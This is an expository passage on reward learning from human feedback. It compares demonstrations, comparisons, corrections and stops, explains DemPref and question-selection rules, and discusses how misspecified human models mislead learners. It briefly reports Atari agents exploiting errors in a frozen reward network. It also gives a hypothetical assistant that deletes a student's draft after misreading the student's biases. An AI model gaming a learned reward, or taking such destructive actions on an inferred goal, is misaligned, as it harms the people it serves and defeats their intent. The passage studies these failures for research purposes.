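In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of feedback in a small grid with two types of cell, so the reward had two weights. They drew queries at random, assumed the teacher never made mistakes, and measured the share of possible weights that still fitted the answers. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest share, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest share, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

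Demonstrations end up telling the robot less than comparisons do because they show only that the best trajectory beats the others, not how the others rank. Suppose the true w in the four-route room is 5.5. However often the owner demonstrates the 10-step route, the robot learns only that w is between 4 and 6. But if the robot asks the owner to compare the 6-step and 16-step routes, neither of which is best, the owner prefers the 16-step route, which shows that w is above 5.

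Corrections can also rank poor trajectories, but only against others that start in the same state. Unlimited corrections are therefore as good as unlimited comparisons if every trajectory starts in the same place, as in this room. A stop compares a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself, so it is evidence only about features the robot meets along that trajectory.

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region than each of the other three kinds, unless that kind already implies every comparison. This fits the earlier result that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories are less ambiguous than demonstrations. The order of the other three comes from a calculation for one layout, so it may differ in other layouts.

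It is also unclear when comparisons overtake demonstrations. In Larian and colleagues' test, comparisons had nearly caught up after 15 queries, but demonstrations still left the smallest region after 20, the largest number tested. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, comparisons narrowed the region more than demonstrations did within ten queries. A program in that simulation chose each query for how much it would narrow the region, whereas random comparisons often repeat information the robot already has.

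### Where the teacher gives feedback

Stops came last in both rankings, but they can be more useful than comparisons when one danger dominates the reward. Larian and colleagues also tested a lava world where stepping on lava had a weight of −8 and each step had a weight of only −0.05. When they spread queries at random over many layouts, stops led to better behaviour than comparisons. The stops clustered at the edge of the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it.

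The environment also limits what feedback can reveal. If every route in a room has 6 steps, then, as with clips of equal length, even unlimited comparisons cannot show whether the owner prefers short routes or long ones. One comparison in a room with routes of different lengths could reveal that preference.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a second environment allows feature differences that no combination of trajectories in the first can produce, some wrong reward fits unlimited feedback from the first environment but not unlimited feedback from the second. The theorem does not establish how much harm the wrong reward would cause. In 200 random layouts, the feasible region ranged from a thin wedge to a large area.

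Their teaching algorithm therefore chooses environments before it chooses feedback:

1. List every inequality that any available piece of feedback could establish in any training environment.
2. Pick the environment that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments cover them all.
3. Within those environments, pick individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

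The team tested this on 50 layouts of a 6-by-6 grid and 50 of the lava world, holding out 10 of each from the teaching. With every kind of feedback, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in the held-out grids and near-optimal behaviour in the held-out lava layouts. The same number of queries spread at random did worse in both worlds. Demonstrations needed the fewest environments, on average 4.3 in the grid and 5.5 in the lava world, while stops needed 5.8 and 12.0. Stops may also be less reliable than the main results suggest. In an appendix that covers all 50 lava layouts, stops left an average loss of 0.188, while the other three kinds of feedback left none.

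The algorithm requires the true reward as an input, so its results show what a well-informed teacher could achieve rather than how a robot could learn from an ordinary owner. The analysis also assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the teacher never makes a mistake.

### Teachers who make mistakes

When the teacher makes mistakes, a comparison can give the robot more information than a demonstration, even if the robot gets only one query. The table shows the information gain, in bits, from a demonstration in the four-route room and from the comparison between its 4-step and 16-step routes.

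| beta | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.91 |

When beta is low, an owner giving a demonstration often takes one of the two middling routes, which reveal less about w. The comparison avoids this by offering only the two routes whose rewards depend on w most differently. In simulated grids, Ghosal and colleagues also found that demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when the teacher was highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when the teacher was less rational, even with the same beta for both kinds of feedback.

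Beta probably differs between kinds of feedback, and Ghosal and colleagues needed only 20 responses of each kind to estimate it. A wrong beta can make the robot misinterpret feedback and ask for the wrong kind. In one simulation, the true beta was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the robot used 1 for all three. Correcting beta helped mainly by improving what the robot asked for. In another simulation, the robot used 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, and correcting beta helped more by improving how the robot interpreted the answers.

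Fitting beta can also compensate for some systematic errors. For a simulated teacher who was short-sighted and gave too much weight to extreme moments, the loss was 0.37 with the default beta of 1, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. Fitting beta cut it to 0.11, and an exact model of the teacher's biases cut it to 0.05. For a teacher who was too optimistic about uncertain outcomes, fitting beta didn't help.

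In the study with seven users, fitting beta helped most when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. That result was highly significant, but the test treated 35 trials from seven people as separate observations. The controls were also difficult, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the user pressed a key. The study therefore shows that beta can differ a lot between kinds of feedback, but it doesn't show that people are generally worse at demonstrating than at comparing.

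### Six kinds of feedback on larger tasks

These experiments used small grids. Metz and colleagues moved to ten larger simulated tasks: six in which a robot learns to move its body, one with a robot arm and three in driving. They generated all the feedback from the true reward and from trained expert policies:

| Kind | How they simulated it |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on a clip's return |
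| Comparison | The clip with the higher return, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A clip of the best expert |
| Correction | The expert's better attempt from the same starting state |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups has the higher average reward |

Each dataset had about 10,000 items. The two kinds of description generally led to the best behaviour, but demonstrations did best on a swimming task. On some tasks, including swimming, every kind of data led to much worse behaviour than training on the true reward did.

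Descriptions probably did well largely because the feedback was simulated. The learner received 10,000 descriptions, each giving the true average reward for a small group of states, and few people could put such numbers on their preferences. When the team reduced the amount of feedback, performance fell noticeably more with ratings and descriptions than with comparisons. The way the team made the smaller datasets may partly explain this, because they sampled from scores and groups they had computed on the full data.

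Adding noise reduced the accuracy of learned rewards more when they came from ratings and comparisons than when they came from descriptions. A moderate amount sometimes improved the agent's behaviour, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly reverses judgments between options of similar quality, which stops the model from putting too much weight on those judgments. But they chose the noise levels rather than measuring people's errors, so this ranking of the kinds of feedback may not hold for human teachers.

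Their results also show that how well the learner recovers the reward is an imperfect measure of how informative the data is. On a simulated humanoid task, agents performed nearly as well as the expert even though the learned rewards correlated poorly with the true one. On a task with a simulated four-legged "ant", the correlation was high but the agents did worse than the expert. A learned reward can be accurate on average but wrong in the states that matter for learning.

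Averaging the reward models learned from all six kinds of data matched the best single kind on one running task, but did no better than the average single kind on a walking task. Corrections were the weakest kind in preliminary tests on an earlier version of the running task, and every pair of kinds that excluded them did better than either kind alone. Adding a poor source can therefore make the result worse, at least when the learner averages the models.

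### What a label costs

Counting queries favours demonstrations, because a demonstration counts the same as a comparison however long it takes. Ghosal and colleagues planned 45 minutes for 25 demonstrations, 25 comparisons, instructions and practice, less than a minute per item. They don't report separate times, but each demonstration lasted at most 25 steps, or about four seconds at the controls. Teaching real robots is much slower. Bıyık writes that adapting a general-purpose robot model to a new task usually takes hundreds of expert demonstrations, which are slow and costly to collect. Comparisons are easier to give, but the robot may need many more of them.

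If a comparison takes five seconds, as it did for the slower of Christiano's contractors, and a demonstration takes a minute, the demonstration has to give the learner as much information as twelve comparisons to justify the time. In the four-route room, it never gives more than about two comparisons' worth. The first demonstration of a complicated movement could give far more, because random attempts would all fail and comparing them would reveal little.

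Accuracy matters as well as speed. If people answer a two-way question correctly with probability p, regardless of which answer is right, the most an answer can be worth is

1 + p · log2(p) + (1 − p) · log2(1 − p) bits.

For the online workers who ranked demonstrations for T-REX, this gives at most 0.47 bits per answer in the game where they were most accurate (88%) and 0.05 bits in the game where they were least accurate (63%). Almost ten answers from the second game are needed to match one from the first. The gap is smaller if most mistakes are on nearly equal pairs, since those mistakes do the learner little harm. Even so, a clearer video or a better-chosen pair can help more than a faster interface.

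Demonstrations are the best choice when there is time for only a few queries and the teacher can do the task well. Comparisons are better when the controls are awkward, when nobody can perform the task, or when there is time for many questions and the robot needs to know how people trade off features. Corrections suit a robot that already does most of the task properly, because the person can start from its attempt. Stops are most useful for locating a serious danger, but the robot needs other data to learn what to do instead.

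If the robot will work in several places, some of the budget should go on teaching it in different environments, even if that leaves time for fewer queries in each.

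## Combining demonstrations with well-chosen questions

A demonstration gives a robot a rough idea of what someone wants, and comparisons can then fill in the details. DemPref, a method from Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, therefore starts with demonstrations and continues with comparisons that the robot chooses itself. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the list of weights w has a length of at most 1. The algorithm has six steps:

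1. Collect the demonstrations.
2. Set the initial belief, b(w), proportional to P(w) · exp(beta_D · w · [sum of phi over the demonstrations]).
3. Find the question Q with the highest information gain minus cost.
4. If this value is below zero, stop and return the current belief.
5. Otherwise, show the person the trajectories in Q and record which one, q, they choose.
6. Multiply the belief in each w by P(q | Q, w), rescale, and return to step 3.

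P(q | Q, w) is the usual Boltzmann rule. In most of the experiments, beta_D, the rationality coefficient for demonstrations, is 0.02, and the coefficient for comparisons is 1. The low beta_D limits how much a clumsy demonstration can distort the belief.

Step 2 omits the full Boltzmann rule's division by Z(w), the sum over every trajectory the person could have shown, which depends on w. Without this division, the owner's walk around the rug would provide no information about the rug, because the walk includes no rug cells and changing the rug's weight doesn't change the expression. Measuring each feature relative to its average over the possible routes largely fixes this when beta_D is small. The walk then has one rug cell fewer than average, so the belief shifts towards a higher penalty.

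### Two rules for choosing a question

The first version of DemPref chose questions by an older rule called volume removal. Imagine the robot's belief as one unit of sand spread over the candidate rewards. After an answer q, the robot multiplies the sand on each candidate by P(q | Q, w), which removes some of it. Volume removal picks the question that removes the most sand on average, before rescaling:

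score = 1 − [sum over answers q of P(q)²],

where P(q) is the probability the robot gives to answer q before asking. With two options, the highest possible score is 0.5, which a question gets when the robot thinks both answers are equally likely.

The newer rule, information gain, also takes account of how sure the person will be:

information gain = H(q) − [average over w of H(q | w)].

H is entropy in bits, and the second term is the person's own uncertainty about which option to choose.

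Volume removal can give an uninformative question the same score as an informative one. In one example, the person answering the first question picks each option half the time, whatever the true reward is. On the second question, the person always picks the first option under half of the candidate rewards and always picks the second option under the other half. The robot expects each answer with probability 0.5 in both cases, so volume removal gives both questions a score of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. Information gain gives the first question 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the second 1 − 0 = 1 bit. An answer to the first question halves the probability of every candidate, so rescaling restores the original belief.

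A question that shows the same trajectory twice is a coin toss of this kind, yet Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher under volume removal. They argue that the rule has worked in practice only because searching all possible trajectories is hard, so the search usually stops at some other high-scoring question, which may be more informative.

Forbidding identical trajectories would help little, because near-duplicates cause almost the same trouble. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely, a robot using volume removal might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

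The table compares the two rules in the earlier four-route room. The penalty per rug step, w, is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 7, and beta is 1. The near-duplicates are two extra routes, one of which is 0.4 steps longer and covers 0.1 fewer rug cells.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The same route twice | 0.50 | 0 |
| Near-duplicates | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| 4-step or 6-step route | 0.39 | 0.33 |
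| 4-step or 16-step route | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Volume removal ranks the near-duplicates above the comparison of the 4-step and 6-step routes, although they provide less than a thirtieth of the information.

Information gain favours easy questions without a separate term for ease, but it relies on the robot's model of when people are unsure. If a bad camera angle makes two very different routes look alike, the robot will still expect a confident answer. Bıyık and colleagues also mention later research suggesting that these easy questions can make people think the robot has learned less than it has.

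### Why demonstrations come first

Bıyık and colleagues argue that a robot learns at least as much by getting demonstrations before asking questions as it does by asking first. The robot doesn't choose the demonstrations, so they contain the same information in either order. But if it already has them, it can avoid asking about things they show.

For example, suppose the owner never makes mistakes, w is again 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the owner's one demonstration comes from another room, where it shows only whether w is above 4. If the demonstration comes first and shows that w is above 4, the robot can ask the owner to choose between the 10-step and 16-step routes, which separates 5 from 7. The robot then knows w and has gained 2 bits in total. If the robot has to ask first, its best question is one that splits the four candidates in half, such as whether the owner prefers the 4-step or the 16-step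 route. The answer also shows only whether w is above 4, so the demonstration adds nothing and the total is 1 bit.

The general proof splits the total into two parts:

total information = [information from the demonstrations] + [further information from the answers].

The first part is the same whether the demonstrations or the questions come first. The second part should be at least as large when the robot uses the demonstrations to choose its questions.

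For a single question, this is certain. For a series, it holds only if the robot plans the best whole series. DemPref picks one question at a time, so it may miss a better combination. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that choosing one question at a time is guaranteed to come close to the best series. The 2021 paper says information gain has no such guarantee when later questions depend on earlier answers.

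The argument also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration before or after the questions. After a few questions, an owner might notice what the robot has misunderstood and demonstrate that. If the robot can request particular demonstrations, they are no longer a passive source of information. Bıyık and colleagues say the best order of several active sources may depend on how informative each one is and how much time or effort it takes.

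In simulations, it made little difference whether the robot used a demonstration before or after choosing its questions. The team compared two robots on four tasks, with 100 random rewards per task. One used a demonstration to choose its 15 questions. The other chose 15 questions without the demonstration and used it only afterwards. The first robot's learned weights were consistently closer to the truth, but only slightly. The team used a single demonstration because the gap would have been even smaller with more. Leaving out the demonstration altogether did much more harm, especially in the first few questions. A demonstration is therefore worth getting even if it has to come after the questions.

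### When to stop asking

DemPref sets a minimum information gain for each question and stops when no question meets its minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.35 bits for every question in the room with four routes, and beta is 1. Comparing the 4-step and 16-step routes gains 0.86 bits, so the robot asks about them. If the owner prefers the 16-step route, w is almost certainly 5 or 7. The best remaining question compares the 6-step and 16-step routes and gains only 0.30 bits, so the robot stops.

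Comparing the 10-step and 16-step routes gains only 0.17 bits, less than comparing the 6-step and 16-step routes. An owner with w = 5 should prefer the 10-step route and an owner with w = 7 the 16-step route, but each by only 1 unit of reward, so both would often answer wrongly. In the comparison with the 6-step route, an owner with w = 5 is indifferent, but an owner with w = 7 prefers the 16-step route by 4 units.

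Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal on average. The answers to different questions overlap in what they reveal, so a series of questions can't provide more information than the total each would provide if asked now. If no single question is worth asking now, a series of them isn't either. But the proof treats the later questions as a fixed list. A robot that adapts its questions can sometimes do better, because one answer may reveal which of two follow-up questions is worth asking. A robot that follows the rule may therefore stop asking a little too early.

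The penalty for asking a question can reflect more than time. In simulations, the team gave a lower penalty to questions whose two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, since people may find these easier to interpret. The rule stopped the questions close to the point where total information minus total penalty was highest.

### Tests of DemPref

In the first experiment, a program took the place of the person on three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a goal with a robot arm. The questions were chosen by volume removal. One demonstration followed by 10 questions produced as accurate a reward as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for the arm. The paper describes runs of 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 presumably come from longer runs or extrapolation.

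Extra demonstrations did not always help. Three demonstrations worked better than one for landing and, in the early stages, for driving. For the arm, three worked worse than one but better than none. A planning program produced the demonstrations, and Bıyık and colleagues think those for the arm were poorer because the task is harder to demonstrate. DemPref treats each demonstration as independent evidence, so several with the same fault can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong reward.

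Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested a way to get more out of a poor demonstration. The robot shows the person the demonstration alongside two new trajectories and asks them to rank all three. The top-ranked one then replaces the demonstration, so every question contains at least one sensible option. In the driving task, 10 of these questions were as effective as about 20 ordinary ones when the demonstration was good, and as effective as far more than 25 when it was poor.

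Palan and colleagues also had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems. One used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations, and the other used DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The robot then did the task with the block in a different place. Participants thought the robot did the task better with DemPref and would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both).

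The team had chosen the amounts of data so that both systems learned about equally well from a simulated person. The difference with real people therefore probably comes from their poor demonstrations. Many struggled with the keyboard controls, and the robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. Several of its learned rewards put too much weight on avoiding the block, which did more harm in a test layout where the block was closer to the robot.

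Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the robot could not prepare the questions in advance because each one depended on the previous answers. One participant said the system with demonstrations alone took less time overall. Another found it hard to tell what the questions were about, perhaps partly because of volume removal.

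### Testing the two question rules

The team compared the two rules directly in later experiments. In simulation, information gain learned faster on all four tasks, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives the average number of wrong answers per run:

| Task | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract control problem | 2.8 | 6.0 |
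| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Tossing an object into a basket | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Robot arm | 3.5 | 5.1 |

When the simulated people could also answer "about equal", wrong answers fell to between 1.1 and 1.7 with information gain and between 2.0 and 2.8 with volume removal. The option particularly helped volume removal, because showing the same trajectory twice was no longer its top-scoring question, but information gain still learned faster.

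These simulated people made mistakes according to the same formula that information gain uses to predict them, so the method also needed testing on real people. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. After each question, they rated how easy it had been to choose on a seven-point scale, and the information-gain questions were rated significantly easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). For driving and tossing, people also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart when the questions came from information gain, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

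### Demonstrations and comparisons on Atari

DemPref assumes a short list of known features. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already used both demonstrations and preferences to train neural networks on nine Atari games. Their agent first learned to imitate an expert's play, then trained on comparisons of short clips, as Christiano's agents had.

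The demonstrations mainly helped the agent explore. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, it made no progress from comparisons alone, because random play rarely produces anything worth comparing. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. As with DemPref, the first demonstration helped most. Using a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using all of them. In *Enduro*, where the expert played relatively poorly, demonstrations made the agent worse.

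Adding about 1,000 comparisons was also enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Most of the answers came from a program with access to the true score, and human answers led to clearly worse results in three games, including *Breakout*. In one variant, the system created extra comparisons by treating a clip of the expert as always better than an early clip of the agent. This fixed the problem in *Private Eye*, where ordinary comparisons had made the agent much worse than pure imitation, but it worsened results in *Breakout*, where the expert had missed the best strategy.

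Ibarz and colleagues tried picking clips on which several reward networks disagreed, as Christiano's team had done, but this worked no better than picking at random and slowed down training. They also found that it was important to keep collecting human comparisons during training. When they trained new agents on a finished reward network without further comparisons, the agents learned to exploit its errors in three games.

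### Choosing questions for neural networks today

To calculate information gain, the robot needs a sample of plausible reward functions. Sampling is easy when the reward function has four weights but hard when it is a neural network with thousands. The usual solution is to train several networks separately, which is slow and provides only a few samples.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) reduce the computation needed. They briefly train one network on a small set of comparisons, record how its weights change, and extract 200 main directions of change. The learner then tracks only how far to move along each direction. It represents its belief about these 200 numbers as a bell-shaped distribution, which it updates after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy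 measurements. Each update uses only the latest answer, while the methods they compare it with retrain on all the answers. The learner can then draw 100 plausible networks from the distribution and calculate the information gain of each possible question.

With 60 questions on each of 12 simulated tasks, the method predicted new preferences at least as well as four alternatives. It was about five times as fast as training five separate networks. Of several rules tested for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

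However, better predictions did not lead to better behaviour, as agents trained on the rewards from the different methods performed about equally well. The answers in the main tests came from a simulated person. When the team used answers from many online workers instead, none of the methods predicted them well, because a single bell-shaped belief suits one person's preferences better than a crowd's. Zhou and Biyik do not know whether the method would work for reward models as large as language models.

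For language models, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains several small reward networks on top of it. The spread of their scores shows how uncertain an answer's reward is. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model and compares the current best answer with a rival. The rival is either another strong answer or the one whose chance of winning varies most across plausible rewards. The second choice avoids the weakness of volume removal, because a pair that is equally likely to go either way for everyone has a 0.5 chance of winning under every reward, so that chance does not vary.

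Choosing questions is less clearly worth the effort for these models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that first selects prompts on which the model is uncertain and then filters pairs of answers by their difference in reward. The method struggled to beat random selection with the same number of labels. This may be because a modern model's own answers already provide a rich set of comparisons, so a random pair is often informative. Choosing well is more useful for a robot that can ask its one owner only 15 questions, since the two movements in most random pairs may be equally bad.

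## When the learner's picture of the teacher is wrong

A learner that assumes the wrong bias can misread what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes people overvalue short-term rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant with that belief might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

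In fact, the student underestimated the work. The Boltzmann rule cannot represent this mistake, because it assumes errors are random rather than systematic. Researchers call this mismatch between the assumed and the real teacher misspecification. More data does not fix it, because a hundred late papers would only raise the probability the learner assigns to the wrong explanation.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

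Perhaps a learner could avoid the problem by assuming nothing about people and working out both their goals and their biases from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible, even for a learner that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Their argument runs as follows:

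1. Behaviour comes from a reward R and a planner p together. The planner turns the reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.
2. For every reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. One that ignores its reward and always outputs that behaviour will do. So behaviour alone rules out no reward at all.
3. The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, which here means the pair with the shortest computer program.
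4. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. Any pair that fits can generate the person's policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The absurd pairs add only a few lines to that program.
5. A pair that we would find reasonable is longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and how large they are.

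A learner that prefers simple explanations will therefore tend to prefer an absurd one. These pairs all fit an owner who always walks around the rug:

| How the owner chooses | What the owner wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | Few steps and a clean rug |
| Walks this way whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | To take exactly the steps they take |
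| Takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | To take any steps but those |
| Takes the worst route | Many steps and a trodden rug |

Step 5 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. Their main evidence is that a full account of human error would need a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The influence was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable planner would have to reproduce both the influence and the difference. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

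The last row of the table does not depend on step 5. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner do the opposite takes very little code, so even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its exact opposite would be nearly as simple. It is less clear how much this would mislead a learner. Under the standard prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so 10 extra bits would make the opposite pair 1,024 times less likely. But the proof only limits how much the two programs differ in length. The actual difference, and which pair is longer, depend on the programming language.

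More environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the learner's assumptions are correct, but they cannot help here, because the pairs predict the same behavior from the owner in every environment. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, notes that in physics we can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. But a robot meant to help has to choose between sparing the rug and trampling it.

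### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The Boltzmann rule contains one. A positive beta means that people tend towards what they want, which rules out the last row of the table.

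Their poker example shows what other assumptions might look like. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These two rewards are opposites. Looking inside Alice's head might show us whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's face, but we would still have to know what each part of the process meant.

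A more practical approach is to watch people pursue goals that the learner already knows. Ghosal and colleagues fitted beta this way. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts what the teacher will do. Their first method trained this network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. Their second method, which used no known rewards, trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the teacher's behavior.

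The simulated teachers moved around small grids. One was optimal and five had biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version. The table shows what share of the maximum true reward an agent earned, on average, when it planned with the inferred reward.

| Learner's model of the teacher | Teachers without noise | Noisy teachers |
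|---|---|---|
| Network, teacher assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, teacher assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network adjusted from an optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, teacher assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of planning with a neural network far outweighs the benefit of learning the teacher's biases. This is true for teachers without noise, where an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption did best, but learning the planner from known rewards worked far better for noisy teachers. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten both, but the team did not test one.

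The second method also depended on starting from an optimal planner. Without that start, the score fell to 3%, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Both methods assume that a person has the same biases in every task, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption. The 8,000 demonstrations used are also more than most owners will provide.

A bias can be useful if the learner knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe two prizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the prizes are worth, and so reveals nothing about them, while an over-optimistic person heads for the larger prize and reveals which one it is. The harm comes from misunderstanding the bias. In the study, errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the teacher improved.

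### Harmless and harmful mistakes

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a learner with unlimited data in a fixed environment:

| The learner assumes the teacher is | The best policy is still right if | The ranking of all policies is still right if |
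|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | the teacher sometimes takes every action, but takes the best ones most often | only beta is wrong |
| Following maximum causal entropy | (no simple condition) | only the weight on randomness is wrong |
| Perfectly optimal | never guaranteed | never guaranteed |

A wrong Boltzmann assumption therefore does less harm than one might expect. Suppose the true w is 5, and the owner absent-mindedly takes the wrong route 30% of the time, no matter how bad that route is. A learner that assumes beta = 1 sees route B on 70% of walks and calculates 2w − 2 = log(0.7 / 0.3), or w = 1.42. This is far too low, but the robot still goes around the rug in the original room. However, the guarantee covers only the environment where the learning took place. In a room where the way around takes 8 steps, the robot would cross the rug and the owner would not.

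A wrong beta is harmless in this analysis because the learner has unlimited data and can see which action is most common. But Ghosal and colleagues found that with one or two observations, too high a beta can seriously harm reward learning.

Errors about the discount or about how the world works are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model can guarantee the right best policy if either is wrong. For example, the robot can go straight to the garden for a reward of 5, or fetch a drink from the kitchen first and earn 10 a step later. An impulsive owner who acts as if gamma were 0.4 values the drink at 4 and goes straight to the garden slightly more often than not. A learner that assumes gamma is 0.9 infers from the same choices that the drink's reward is only 4.44. If the owner would on reflection want the robot to use 0.9, it should fetch the drink, but with the learned reward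 it will go straight to the garden. Engineers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, so this error is easy to make.

The theorem requires exactly the right policy, so it does not show how bad a small error would be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had examined that question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, with one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

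The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible teacher who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. In the paper's example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours either low or high numbers. The teacher chooses numbers in a tiny interval around 1 unusually often, but only when the reward favours low numbers. The interval is so small that this barely changes the teacher's overall behaviour. But if the one demonstration falls inside it, the learner infers that the reward favours high numbers when it actually favours low ones.

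The construction is contrived, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the data is. The encouraging result rules out such cases by assuming that the probabilities of actions change smoothly with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · D,

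where D is the average divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities in the states the teacher visits, and c measures how strongly the assumption holds. A better model of the teacher therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error. Because the error is squared, D has to fall to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give an example of a small grid in which going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not when it is between them. The limits can also be too loose to be informative. Suppose the teacher's discount is 0.8 and the learner assumes it is 0.9, with five actions and rewards of at most 1. Their formula then guarantees only that D is at most 50, which allows almost any behaviour.

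Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In small grids and a moon-landing game, simulated biases that changed behaviour only slightly led to small errors in the reward. The team also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's model was changed from near-optimal play towards a copy of the human play, its estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved. However, each experiment estimated only one unknown number, and every change to the model brought it closer to the teacher's true behaviour. A real attempt to improve a model might correct one bias and introduce another.

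Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure error. Hong and colleagues compare the numerical values of the two rewards. Skalse and Abate first remove differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping and scale. They then measure the remaining distance, which ranges from 0 for rewards that rank policies the same way to 1 for opposite rewards.

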